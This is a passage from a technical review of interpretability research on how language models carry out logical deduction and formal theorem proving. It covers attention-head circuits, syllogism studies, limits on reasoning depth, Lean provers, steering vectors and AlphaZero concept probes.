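They also patched each head's keys, values and query separately. A head reads keys and values from other positions, and its query, a vector at the position it writes to, determines which keys get the most weight. For the rule-locating heads, patching the query had a large effect, as one would expect if the question determines which rule they attend to. For the rule-moving heads, only the value mattered, so they read from the same place whatever the question is, and only the content changes. The query also mattered for the fact-processing and decision heads.

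The researchers also tested the heads by swapping the order of the two rules, which changes where a head has to attend but not the answer. When they patched in keys from a prompt with the rules swapped, the rule-locating heads had the largest effect on the answer. When they swapped the truth values of the facts instead, the fact-processing heads had the largest effect.

The MLPs mattered little, with most scoring below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means a complete change of answer. In arithmetic, MLPs combine the two numbers into a new one. In this task, the first token of the answer is already in the prompt, so the model only has to find and copy it.

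### Are 13 heads enough?

To test whether the circuit suffices, the researchers ran the model on the question about C. From the question onwards, they let only the chosen attention heads run normally and fixed the rest at their activations for the question about E. A score of 1 means the model favors "A" over "D" by the usual margin, and −1 means it favors "D" over "A" by the same margin.

| Heads that run normally | Score |
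| --- | --- |
| None | −1.0 |
| All 13 | 0.94 |
| All but the rule-locating heads | −0.97 |
| All but the rule-moving heads | −0.40 |
| All but the fact-processing heads | 0.17 |
| All but the decision heads | −1.11 |

All four groups are therefore necessary, and together they restore nearly the whole preference. But the MLPs and everything before the question also ran normally, so the 13 heads aren't sufficient by themselves. The score also compares "A" with "D", which belong to different rules, so it mainly shows that the circuit selects the right rule. It provides little evidence about whether the circuit would choose "A" over "B". The evidence for that choice comes from the swapped facts.

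The researchers call the models' reasoning "lazy" because the circuit does little at positions before the question. Patching activations between prompts that differ only in the question can't establish this, because earlier positions in these models can't attend to later ones. The activations before the question are therefore the same in both prompts, and patching them has no effect even if they contain useful intermediate results.

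The other two models have the same four groups, with some differences. In Gemma-2-27B, several fact-processing heads affect the output directly instead of going through the decision heads, and additional heads respond to the words "and" and "or". Three-layer transformers trained only on this task solved it almost perfectly, but their steps were harder to separate. Specialized training seems to have made the computation harder to analyze here, although it made modular addition easier to analyze.

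### Syllogisms and the repeated term

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) studies how GPT-2 Medium completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The paper counts an answer as correct if the model gives C a higher probability than B.

The circuit works mostly by ruling out B:

1. Some early heads push the model towards B, because "all A are" was followed by B in the first premise.
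2. Other heads detect that B occurs in both premises.
3. Head 10 in layer 11 carries this information from the second B to the position of C, in a form that lowers the score of B.
4. Later heads carry the result to the last position and copy C.

To find the third step, Kim and colleagues broke the link between the premises by replacing the second B with an unused letter, then restored activations from the original prompt. They also tested the whole circuit by ablation. Removing its heads lowered the model's preference for C, while keeping them and replacing the outputs of all other heads with their averages restored it completely.

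Kim and colleagues describe this as error correction and note that human experts apply rules of inference instead. The circuit gives the valid answer, apparently without needing to represent what "all" means. They then tested the circuit on all 15 syllogism forms that are valid without further assumptions. They found only four forms in which the circuit was necessary and sufficient and the model favored the right term on average. Accuracy reached 60% only on these four. In eight others, the model chose the wrong term more often than not.

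Every form tested was valid, so the results don't show whether the circuit can recognise an invalid one. For example, "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are C" also has a repeated term, but its conclusion doesn't follow. The task doesn't let the model answer that no conclusion follows.

Patching showed similar patterns in Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, but two Qwen 2.5 models suppressed the middle term at the last position. A similar pattern doesn't guarantee correct answers, since Pythia-1B got only 30% of the syllogisms with letters right, while Llama-3.2-1B got all of them right.

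### When the premises are false

An argument can be valid even when a premise is false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are blond." When Kim and colleagues replaced the letters with words, the circuit was still necessary, but it was largely sufficient only when the premises were true.

They attribute this to other heads, which carry beliefs about the world that contaminate the circuit. A second experiment supports the idea that such beliefs have some influence. The subject of the argument shouldn't affect the choice between the other two terms, and changing it made almost no difference on average when the terms were letters. When the terms were words, changing the subject lowered the preference for the right answer by 0.66, about three times the baseline, though the effect varied greatly between prompts.

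But contamination can't be the whole explanation. The sufficiency test averages out every head outside the circuit, including any that carry contaminating beliefs. If those heads only interfered, performance should have recovered. GPT-2 Medium must also depend on some heads outside the circuit to get arguments with false premises right. And false premises don't always make the task harder. Llama's accuracy fell from 81% with true premises to 70% with false ones, but Pythia-1B's rose from 31% to 43%.

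### More rules, and a second step

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies 11 kinds of logical rule, including De Morgan's laws, in four models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. A simple prompt gives the values of A and B, defines C as "not A or not B", and asks for the value of C. Harder prompts require the model to work out an intermediate value first.

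In all four models, the facts matter most in early layers, the formula in middle layers and the question in late layers. This order held when the formula came before the facts, so it doesn't just follow the order of the text. It also held for two-step inferences, although the late stage became broader. On harder problems, the answer depended more on late-layer activations at the facts' positions, perhaps because the model had to retrieve the facts again.

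When the facts come first, by the middle layers the last token of the formula contains information that determines the answer, although the question comes later. These models are therefore less "lazy" than those in *A Implies B*, perhaps because they can evaluate a single formula without the question.

The evidence for specialised heads is weaker. In Qwen3, removing them did much more damage than removing other heads, but the groups didn't separate cleanly in Llama, and removing almost any heads damaged Mistral's performance. Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs of prompts that a model got right both before and after a fact changed. For Llama and Mistral, this was between 35% and 40% of the pairs, so the results provide little evidence about how these models fail.

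### What a proof adds

Even an elementary proof requires steps that none of these circuits perform. To prove that every even number has an even square, one takes an arbitrary even number $n$ and replaces "even" with its definition, so that $n = 2k$ for some whole number $k$. Then $n^2 = 4k^2 = 2(2k^2)$, which is twice a whole number.

The proof has to hold for every $n$, whereas each letter in the logic problems stands for one statement. The definition of "even" isn't among the premises, so the model has to recall it. The proof also needs the expression $2k^2$, which isn't in the problem, so a decision head that copies a token from the prompt couldn't supply it.

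Choosing a rule is also much harder in mathematical proof. The rule-locating heads select between two rules, and the right one ends with the same letter as the question. A mathematician may have thousands of lemmas to choose from, and a useful one may not resemble the goal until several definitions are expanded. Researchers have tested the number of steps more directly than the other differences.

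### Longer deductions in one pass

A model that answers immediately has to complete every reasoning step within its layers. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, calls the number of layers the primary bottleneck. Vompa and Tammet studied this limit in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) by training small transformers to judge whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. They define depth as the number of rounds of rule application needed to reach the statement. If P and Q are facts, and the rules are "P and Q imply R" and "R implies S", then S has depth 2.

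The training problems had depths up to 6. At those depths, direct answers became about as accurate as answers with written steps as the number of layers increased, up to 128, but written steps still worked better on deeper problems. In networks with more layers, a probe could also tell more reliably which intermediate statements were provable. This is consistent with a network that applies the rules round by round, but Vompa and Tammet didn't test this explanation causally, and they caution that a model may learn more than one algorithm.

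*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses a task closer to a chain of one-premise rules. Several paths lead out from a central point, and the model has to name the first point on the path that ends at a given target. A small transformer learned to do this for paths of three steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to do it for five. GPT-5.4 managed seven steps with examples in the prompt and its written reasoning switched off. Success here means only that the model performed detectably above chance.

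In the small transformer, attention concentrated on the path from the target back to the centre, which suggests that the model works backwards. The limits seem to come partly from training, because models trained on five steps could handle up to eight. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned at least 15 steps from a mix of easy and hard problems.

Ordinary pre-training may provide even less. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), most models, including some with 8 billion parameters, stayed near chance when they had to follow one link between people and then recall a birth year.

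Some models carry out intermediate steps in hidden vectors instead of words. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines one that calculates chains of polynomials. The intermediate results were visible in its hidden steps for chains of two and three operations, but for longer chains the full sequence was not visible, and patching revealed a direct route from the last input to the answer. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) reports a better result for models trained from scratch to search graphs. Models with recurrent hidden steps handled longer chains than they had trained on, and their activations looked like a search spreading forwards from the start. Models trained on written steps relied more on local features of the graph and generalised poorly.

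### Longer deductions with written steps

When a model writes out its steps, it turns a deep deduction into many shallow ones. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, looked for the circuits behind each written step in four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Each problem contained 8 to 18 rules and facts. At each step, the model lists what it has established so far, selects one or more premises, and selects a rule.

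The researchers found attention heads that read the facts and rules, mostly in earlier layers, and heads that match conditions and make selections in later layers. Rule selection was especially concentrated in Llama-3.1-8B, where restoring a single head raised the probability of the right rule by more than 30 percentage points. Zeroing about 3% of all heads reduced the accuracy of individual steps to nearly zero, while zeroing the same number of random heads did much less damage. On two established logic benchmarks, the models' outputs kept the format of a proof, but the answers were mostly guesses.

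This shows that the heads are necessary, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't test whether they are sufficient. Removing all of them also hurt performance on general-knowledge questions much more than removing random heads did, so their role isn't limited to deduction. Because the model writes down what it has established, the circuit doesn't have to keep track of a long proof internally.

The evidence on much longer deductions comes from models' answers, not their circuits. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) asked eight reasoning models whether statements were provable, at depths up to 22. All eight did well on shallow problems, but most were near chance beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5, the best of them, was 67% accurate at depth 20.

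Depth understates the size of these problems, because a rule can have several conditions, each with its own chain of rules. At depth 22, the typical prompt has 62,000 tokens, and the proof needs every rule and fact in it. To separate depth from length, Al-Negheimish and colleagues gave four open models questions of different depths about the same set of rules, with prompts of about 2,600 tokens. Accuracy fell from 86% at depth 0, where the model only has to find a fact, to 68% at depth 10. The same models were 99% accurate at depth 0 in much shorter prompts, so accuracy depends on both depth and length.

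Many of the models answered "unprovable" more often as the problems got deeper. Even a correct answer could rest on a wrong reason. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly identified 84 statements as unprovable, but its reasoning summaries gave the correct missing fact for only 34 of them.

Where the decline begins depends on the model and the task. According to *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025), OpenAI's o3 fell to about chance on proof-planning problems that required looking 300 or more steps ahead. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models had to fill in missing parts of proofs. Most of the ten best did worse on longer proofs, but the decline was slight for the top four, and Gemini 3.1 did about equally well at every length tested.

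## What is known about the inside of neural theorem provers

A neural theorem prover is a language model that writes proofs for a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle that checks formal proofs. A proof assistant computes the exact effect of every step, so it could supply labels for probes, as a formula does for arithmetic. But most of the evidence below comes from what provers write, and very little from their activations.

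### A three-line proof

This Lean theorem states that if $a = b$, then $b = a$:

```
theorem swap_sides (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) : b = a := by
  symm
  exact h
```

The first line introduces two natural numbers, a hypothesis named `h`, and the statement to prove. The other two lines are tactics, commands that turn one proof state into the next. A proof state lists the available hypotheses and the goals left to prove.

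| Point in the proof | Hypothesis | Open goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before `symm` | `h : a = b` | `b = a` |
| After `symm` | `h : a = b` | `a = b` |
| After `exact h` | | None |

The tactic `symm` swaps the two sides of the goal, and `exact h` closes the goal because it is now identical to the hypothesis. Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, treat each tactic $t$ as a function on proof states. A sequence of tactics proves a theorem with initial state $S_0$ if

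$$(t_k \circ \dots \circ t_1)(S_0) = \varnothing$$

where $\varnothing$ is the state with no goals left.

Unlike the group operations in earlier sections, many tactics have no inverse. For example, suppose the hypothesis is $x > 1$ for a real number $x$, and the goal is $x^2 > x$. A tactic can replace the hypothesis with the weaker $x > 0$, but no later tactic can recover the original. The goal is then unprovable, since it is false for $x = 1/2$.

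While the user writes tactics, Lean builds a complete formal proof in the background. *ProofBridge* (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025) explains that a small program called the kernel then checks this proof against the rules of Lean's logic. If the kernel accepts it, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms, however unreliable the model that wrote the proof. The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended, so a badly translated problem can still have a valid proof.

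The kernel also doesn't show why the model chose a step. The tactic `exact h.symm` would have proved the theorem in one step, and so would `rw [h]`, which replaces `a` with `b` in the goal. The kernel accepts the proof whether the model chose `symm` because it represents equality as symmetric or because `symm` often follows goals of this shape in its training data.

### Two kinds of prover

A step-by-step prover receives the current proof state as text and proposes a tactic. Lean runs the tactic and returns the new state, which becomes the next input. The probability of a whole proof is therefore

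$$P(t_1, \dots, t_k) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} m(t_i \mid S_{i-1})$$

where $m$ is the model's distribution over tactics and $S_{i-1}$ is the state before step $i$. These provers usually come with a search procedure. Best-first search, a common choice, keeps a list of unexplored states and continues from the one whose preceding tactics the model considered most probable.

A whole-proof generator reads the theorem and writes all the tactics in one pass. Lean checks only the finished proof, so the model doesn't receive the intermediate proof states. This saves time, but one early mistake can invalidate everything after it. Many recent generators also write informal reasoning before the formal proof. On miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 formalised competition problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B writes about ten times as many tokens per attempt with reasoning as without it.

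According to Olejniczak and colleagues, whole-proof generators now usually outperform step-by-step provers. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that their 32-billion-parameter generator proves 93.0% of the 244 problems in miniF2F's test half, the best result among open provers at the time. Their 4-billion-parameter model proves 86.1% within 32 attempts per problem, compared with 82.4% for the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. On PutnamBench, a much harder set of problems from a university competition, the 32-billion-parameter model solves 93 of 672, or 14%.

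These results matter for interpretability because researchers can examine the activations of open models. Systems such as DeepMind's AlphaProof, which have reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, are not available for this kind of study.

### Does a prover keep track of the proof state?

In a step-by-step prover, the goal is part of the prompt, so a probe that recovers the goal from the model's activations may only be recovering text the model was given. It would be more informative to test whether the model represents something that the text doesn't show directly, for example that a hypothesis is strong enough to prove the goal.

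Whole-proof generators allow a more interesting test because they aren't shown the new goal after each tactic. After writing `symm`, for example, the model may need to work out for itself that the goal is now `a = b` in order to choose the next tactic reliably. Lean could supply exact labels for the proof state after every line, including the number of open goals, the available hypotheses and the type of every expression.

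The small theorem also allows a causal test of whether the model uses the state. The tactic `exact h` finishes the proof after `symm`, but without `symm` it fails and `exact h.symm` works. A researcher could copy the activations that seem to encode the goal from a run with `symm` into a run without it. If those activations control the choice of tactic, the model should write `exact h`, which Lean would reject. None of the prover studies discussed here runs this test or traces a circuit.

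### Restating a theorem

Behavioural evidence can at least show whether a prover responds to a theorem's content or to its wording. Olejniczak and colleagues built a benchmark for this, miniF2F-rw, by having GPT-5.4 write 5 to 15 restatements of every miniF2F problem. One problem is to prove that the set of positive whole numbers satisfying $x^2 + 4x + 4 < 20$ has two elements. A restatement changes the condition to $(x+2)^2 < 20$ and the conclusion to "2 equals the size of the set".

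For each restatement, the researchers formally certified that a proof of either version gives a proof of the other. To derive the original from the restatement, they showed that the original's hypotheses imply the restatement's and that the restatement's conclusion implies the original's. They then did the same in the other direction. They also removed some restatements by hand, such as those that replaced 1 with the factorial of 0. The final benchmark has 5,726 statements.

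The table shows the percentage of problems that each prover solved at least once in eight attempts. For the restated problems, all eight attempts were on one randomly chosen restatement.

| Prover | Validation, original | Validation, restated | Test, original | Test, restated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 57.7 | 51.6 | 51.7 | 47.4 |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 58.6 | 53.9 | 52.9 | 49.5 |
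| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 78.4 | 71.1 | 61.7 | 59.7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B with reasoning | 78.1 | 75.9 | 71.0 | 68.5 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B with reasoning | 81.1 | 79.5 | 74.6 | 72.9 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B with reasoning | 73.4 | 70.9 | 68.2 | 66.5 |

Every prover did worse on the restatements, but the drops were smaller for provers that reason first. Those provers lost between 2.8 and 4.7 percentage points with a single attempt, and between 0.6 and 2.0 with 32 attempts.

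DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B without reasoning lost 7.3 points on the validation problems but 2.0 on the test problems. Olejniczak and colleagues suspect that its developers used the validation problems to choose between versions of the model, which would have favoured a version suited to the exact wording of those problems. With reasoning, the model lost about the same on both sets (2.2 and 2.5 points), so writing out its reasoning may make it less dependent on familiar phrasing.

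The effects on single problems can be much larger than these averages. In several cases, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed all 64 attempts at the original statement but succeeded in 8 or even all 16 of its attempts at a restatement. The researchers chose these examples, so we can't tell from them how common such reversals are. But chance can't plausibly explain a change from 0 out of 64 to 16 out of 16.

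A prover can exploit this sensitivity by dividing its attempts among several versions of a problem. Suppose its attempts at one version always fail, while each attempt at another succeeds half the time. If it spends eight attempts on a version chosen at random, its chance of success is about 50%, because half the time it picks the version it can't solve. If it makes four attempts at each, its chance is $1 - 0.5^4 \approx 94\%$. With 64 attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 improved from 66.8% to 68.8% on the test half when the researchers divided the attempts among eight prepared restatements. On a set of transformed inequalities, for which a program generated the restatements, it improved from 37.3% to 45.5%.

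The provers can therefore prove some theorems only after they are restated. This is evidence that the provers don't represent theorems by mathematical content alone, at least in the whole-proof generators that Olejniczak and colleagues tested. But perfect invariance may be an unreasonable standard. Any two provable statements imply each other, so logical equivalence alone can't show that two statements have the same content, and the researchers had to judge which restatements preserved it. Even a mild restatement can require a longer proof. For example, Lean doesn't automatically treat $n + 1$ and $1 + n$ as the same expression, so a proof that works for one may fail for the other.

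Step-by-step provers are consistent in a narrower sense. If two statements differ only in notation, such as `π` and `Real.pi`, Lean turns them into the same initial state, so the prover receives the same input. Olejniczak and colleagues also prove that, if such a prover applies one tactic after another without searching, its later steps depend only on the state it has reached. Both properties follow from how the prover receives its input, so the model doesn't have to learn them. It may still respond differently to $n + 1$ and $1 + n$, which produce different states.

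Leang and colleagues also made variants of the miniF2F test problems and found that every prover they evaluated was less accurate on them. The variants include reformulations, simplifications, generalisations and proposed lemmas, so the drop in accuracy reflects changes in difficulty as well as sensitivity to wording.

Certified restatements could be a useful control for interpretability. A probe for a mathematical property of a theorem should give the same result on every restatement that preserves the property. If it doesn't, it has probably learned something about the wording.

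### Choosing a tactic

Lean can label any candidate tactic exactly by running it and reporting whether it works, how many goals remain and, if it fails, the kind of error. Leang and colleagues sorted the failures of their training pipeline into seven categories, including unsolved goals, mismatched types and lemmas that don't exist. A probe could test whether a model's activations predict such an error before the model writes the tactic.

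It is harder to label a tactic as a good or bad choice. A valid tactic may not lead to a proof, and because tactics take arguments, there are infinitely many alternatives to compare it with. Finding a proof shows that the chosen path works, but a failed search may only have ended too early.

In *Activation Steering in Neural Theorem Provers*, Kirtania (2025) observed that a model may include the right tactic among its candidates but rank it too low. Kirtania tried to correct the ranking with a steering vector in two step-by-step provers, Llemma and InternLM2, each with 7 billion parameters.

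The vector comes from pairs of prompts about the same proof state. Kirtania took about 10,000 states and tactics from the training data of an earlier prover, Lean-STaR. One prompt in each pair presents the state alone, and the other adds informal reasoning by GPT-4 about the mathematical principles involved. In one example about powers, InternLM2 first generated `rfl`, which works only if both sides of an equation are the same by definition. With GPT-4's reasoning in the prompt, it generated `rw [pow_mul]`, which applies the rule $a^{mn} = (a^m)^n$.

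Kirtania kept the pairs for which InternLM2 proposed two different tactics, and checked the tactics in Lean. According to the paper's introduction, the model predicts the right tactic with the added reasoning and the wrong one without it. But according to the methods section, both tactics are valid, and Kirtania assumed the one proposed with reasoning was better. If the methods section is right, the pairs don't separate correct tactics from incorrect ones.

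For each layer, Kirtania subtracted the residual stream at the last token of the plain prompt from the one at the last token of the prompt with reasoning. The average difference over all pairs, scaled to length one, is the steering direction $u$. If $\bar z$ is the average component along $u$ for prompts with reasoning, the intervention on a state $x$ is

$$x' = x + (\bar z - x \cdot u)\,u$$

For instance, if the state's component along $u$ is 1.2 and the average for prompts with reasoning is 3.0, the intervention adds 1.8 times $u$ to bring the component to that average. This is the causal-subspace swap with a single direction, except that the new value is an average instead of the value from a second prompt. The intervention applies to one layer, at all token positions.

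### What steering improved

The table shows the percentage of the 244 miniF2F test problems that each model solved. With "search", the model proposes 32 tactics at each state. With "sampling", it makes 32 attempts and proposes one tactic at a time. As a control, Kirtania also steered with random vectors.

| Model | Method | No steering | Random vector | Steering vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
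| Llemma 7B | Search | 26.2 | 19.2 | 26.3 |
| Llemma 7B | Sampling | Not reported | 22.7 | 28.1 |
| InternLM2 7B | Search | 30.3 | 18.9 | 26.8 |
| InternLM2 7B | Sampling | Not reported | 21.4 | 32.4 |

The table doesn't support Kirtania's conclusion that steering significantly improves on the base models. It gives unsteered results only for search, where steering made no difference to Llemma (one problem is 0.4 percentage points) and lowered InternLM2's score by 3.5 points. The best result, 32.4%, came from sampling, so there is no unsteered result to compare it with. Sampling may simply work better than search for these models. Two other versions of InternLM2 that write out thoughts before each tactic, one of them Lean-STaR, also scored higher with sampling, by 1.6 and 2.9 points.

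The steering vector beat the random vectors in all four comparisons, by between 5 and 11 points. But with search, the random vectors lowered accuracy well below the unsteered models' level. The control shows that the direction matters, since steering in a random direction does more harm than steering in the chosen one, but it doesn't show that steering in the chosen direction helps. Kirtania suggests that backup circuits explain why the models still solve some problems with random vectors, but a simpler explanation is that the random vectors only partly damaged the models.

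A later version of the paper adds examples from a newer model, InternLM2.5. It reports that steering produces many proofs that the base model doesn't find, and a corresponding increase in failures. Kirtania attributes the failures to biases in the data used to make the vector, which may suit some kinds of theorem better than others. But almost any disturbance is likely to make a model lose some proofs and gain others, as harmless changes in wording do with DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

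### Concept, strategy or style?

Even if the benefit were clear, the vector probably wouldn't represent a mathematical concept. Kirtania averaged the differences over thousands of unrelated proof states to remove whatever depends on the individual problem. Anything to do with powers in one pair mostly disappears from an average that also includes sets, inequalities and divisibility. The average keeps whatever the prompts with reasoning have in common, which could be a general strategy, such as establishing intermediate facts first, or just the presence of explanatory text.

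The examples in the later version fit the second possibility at least as well. The steered model writes comments between the steps of its formal proofs, and Kirtania reports that a few of these comments were wrong although the proof was correct. So the model doesn't always need correct comments to find a proof.

The paper also compares a steered and an unsteered proof of one theorem: if $t^4$ and $5t^2 - 6$ are equal at $t = x$ and at $t = y$, and $x^2 < y^2$, then $y^2 - x^2 = 1$. Kirtania argues that steering made the model more sensitive to the algebra, because the steered proof uses a standard lemma about products that equal zero, while the unsteered proof splits into cases by whether one factor is zero. But both proofs use the same mathematical idea. They derive $(x^2-2)(x^2-3) = 0$, conclude that $x^2$ is 2 or 3, do the same for $y$, and go through the cases. The visible differences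 are the comments and the choice of commands.

Kirtania applied the vector while InternLM2.5 wrote proofs in Rocq, to test whether it captures more than patterns specific to one language. The steered model proved a theorem from the 1988 Putnam competition in Rocq but failed to prove it in Lean. The theorem is that every composite number $n$ has the form $xy + yz + zx + 1$ with positive whole numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$. (If $n = ab$, one can take $x = a-1$, $y = b-1$ and $z = 1$.) Kirtania takes the result as a sign that the vector contains reasoning features that don't depend on the proof assistant. One success is very weak evidence for this, particularly since Kirtania doesn't report whether the unsteered model could also prove the theorem in Rocq.

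A second control would help separate these explanations. It would use a vector built from prompts with equally long commentary that is irrelevant to the proof state. If this vector worked as well as the original, the effect would come from the style of the prompt. To look for a concept, a researcher could instead use Lean to find states where a particular lemma applies and similar states where it doesn't, with no added commentary in either. A direction that separated them and made the model use that lemma more often, but only where it applies, would be much better evidence of a concept. Kirtania leaves the mechanisms behind the effect, and how different layers represent logical structure, to future work.

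### Retrieving lemmas and proofs

A proof often depends on finding the right lemma in a library. Some step-by-step provers, such as ReProver, therefore have a component that retrieves lemmas the model can use when it writes a tactic. Retrieval systems typically turn the query and each library entry into vectors, then choose the entries whose vectors are closest to the query's.

Jana and colleagues extended this idea from single lemmas to whole proofs. Their system, ProofBridge, translates a theorem and its proof from ordinary language into Lean. To guide the translation, it retrieves formal proofs that resemble the informal one. This requires a joint embedding, a space in which an informal proof and its Lean version have nearby vectors.

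One encoder reads the informal text. The other reads the sequence of proof states that the Lean proof passes through, turns each state into a list of 1,472 numbers, and averages these lists. Two linear layers then map both results into a space with 512 dimensions. Training uses batches of matching pairs. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine of the angle between the vectors for informal proof $i$ and Lean proof $j$, the loss for informal proof $i$ is

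$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is small if informal proof $i$ is much closer to its own Lean version than to the others in the batch. A matching term trains retrieval in the other direction, from Lean to informal text.

ProofBridge ranked the correct Lean proof first 3.28 times as often as a general-purpose text encoder. That encoder had no special training on Lean, so much of the difference may come from familiarity with the language. The full system produced a translation that passed Lean's checks and preserved the theorem's meaning for more problems than the model it was built on, a gain of 31 percentage points. It also includes further training and repeated repair of failed translations, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the embedding alone.

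Jana and colleagues intend the embedding to capture the structure of a proof, including the tactics and the order of the states. But the encoder receives only the states, so a tactic affects the embedding only through the states it produces, and averaging the states discards their order. The training task also requires little understanding of structure, because the other proofs in a batch are random and a model can often find the match from shared numbers, symbols or subject matter. Proofs of the same theorem by different methods, or certified restatements, would be a better test.

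The joint embedding also provides no direct evidence about how a prover represents proofs, because its encoders are separate models trained to align the two languages. By contrast, Juan and colleagues found that numbers from text and images had similar arrangements in Gemma, even though they had not trained the model to align them. The equivalent experiment for proofs would compare a prover's own activations on informal and formal versions of the same argument.

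Lean could provide labels for such experiments. It can test whether a lemma applies to a given proof state. Olejniczak and colleagues use this to generate restatements of an expression by matching it against lemmas from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. More than 30,000 of these hold without extra conditions. A finished proof also records which lemmas it used.

As with tactics, it is harder to label which lemmas are useful than which ones apply, so a probe for relevance would have much noisier labels. The lemma that $x + y = y + x$ applies to almost any sum but rarely advances the proof. A lemma missing from one proof may be central to another proof of the same theorem, so a researcher can't safely treat every unused lemma as irrelevant.

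### Estimating progress

In *LeanProgress*, George, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how many tactics remain in a proof. They used Reprover to search for proofs of theorems in Mathlib and another collection, and kept the shortest proof found for each theorem. They labeled each proof state with the number of steps left in that proof. Most of the proofs had only one or two steps, so they discarded most of the short ones, which raised the average length from 2.5 to 10.1 steps. They kept all the states from a theorem together in either the training set or the test set, which prevents the leak that can inflate the results of probes on chains of thought.

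| Input to the predictor | Exactly right | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current proof state | 62.5% | 5.08 steps |
| Current state and all earlier tactics | 75.8% | 3.15 steps |

The average error is large for a model that is usually exactly right. Correct predictions contribute no error, so the wrong ones must be off by about 13 steps on average. The predictor was also exactly right 78.2% of the time on the longest proofs, those of 21 steps or more. This accuracy is surprising for such a difficult task, and may mean that many long proofs repeat the same few tactics.

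Including earlier tactics improved the predictions. A perfect predictor of the smallest number of steps needed to finish wouldn't need them, because that number depends only on the current state. George and colleagues suggest that the earlier tactics show the overall strategy. The tactics may help the predictor guess which proof Reprover happened to find, as well as how far away the goal is.

To use the predictions in a search, they gave each state the score

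$$C = \alpha N + (1-\alpha)P$$

where $P$ comes from the probabilities of the tactics so far, and $N$ is higher when the predictor expects fewer remaining steps. With $\alpha = 0$, the search ignores the predictor and proves 41.4% of the theorems in a Mathlib test set. With $\alpha = 0.2$ it proves 45.2%, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ it proves 44.5%. When it relies on the predictor alone, the figure falls to 18.5%.

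One likely reason for this fall is that the predictor was trained only on successful proofs, where every state has a finite number of steps left. If a search weakens $x > 1$ to $x > 0$ while trying to prove $x^2 > x$, no number of steps will finish the proof, but the predictor will still output a finite number.

Lean can supply the progress label less exactly than any other. It can confirm that a given sequence of tactics finishes a proof, which gives an upper limit on the number of steps needed, but it can't in general show that no shorter sequence exists. The count also depends on how much each tactic does. The theorem about $a = b$ is two steps from the end if the prover uses `symm` and `exact h`, but only one if it uses `exact h.symm`.

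The predictor is also a separate model with 1.3 billion parameters, so its accuracy doesn't show whether Reprover itself represents how much of a proof remains. A probe on Reprover's activations could test this with the same labels, if the researchers added states from failed searches and compared the probe with a predictor given only the length of the proof so far.

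## Finding concepts that people did not supply

A probe needs labels, so it can only find a concept that someone has already named. If a strong mathematical system relied on ideas that mathematicians don't have, probes for known concepts would miss them. Researchers have tried to overcome this limit in chess, using DeepMind's AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without training on human games.

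### Human concepts in a self-taught network

AlphaZero's network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. AlphaZero selects a move using Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that uses the network to explore possible continuations.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether the network had learned human chess concepts without being given them. Conventional chess engines contain formulas for many of these concepts, such as mobility and king safety, so labels were easy to compute. The researchers trained sparse linear probes for each concept at every block of the network and at many points in training. The probes predicted many concepts more accurately from the activations than from the raw board input, which suggests that the network computes them. A second training run gave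 very similar results.

They also tried to predict the network's evaluation of a position from human concepts. Early in training, the evaluation depended mainly on material (which pieces each side has), and king safety and mobility became important much later. The human concepts didn't fully account for what the network had learned. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that probes like these measure only correlation.

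### A vector from two lines of play

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method that needs no labels. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass to another to help it solve a task, and they assume the network represents each concept as a direction in its activations.

The researchers first looked for positions where AlphaZero's knowledge was likely to be advanced. They compared two versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, and kept only the positions where the two preferred different moves.

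In each position, the search produces a preferred continuation and others that it rates as worse. Schut and colleagues assume that AlphaZero prefers the first because it contains more of some concept. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the network's activations after $t$ moves of the preferred and the worse continuation, they look for the vector

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t \le T$$

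Minimising the sum of absolute values favours vectors with few nonzero entries. (A vector of zeros satisfies these inequalities, so the calculation needs some minimum gap to rule it out.)

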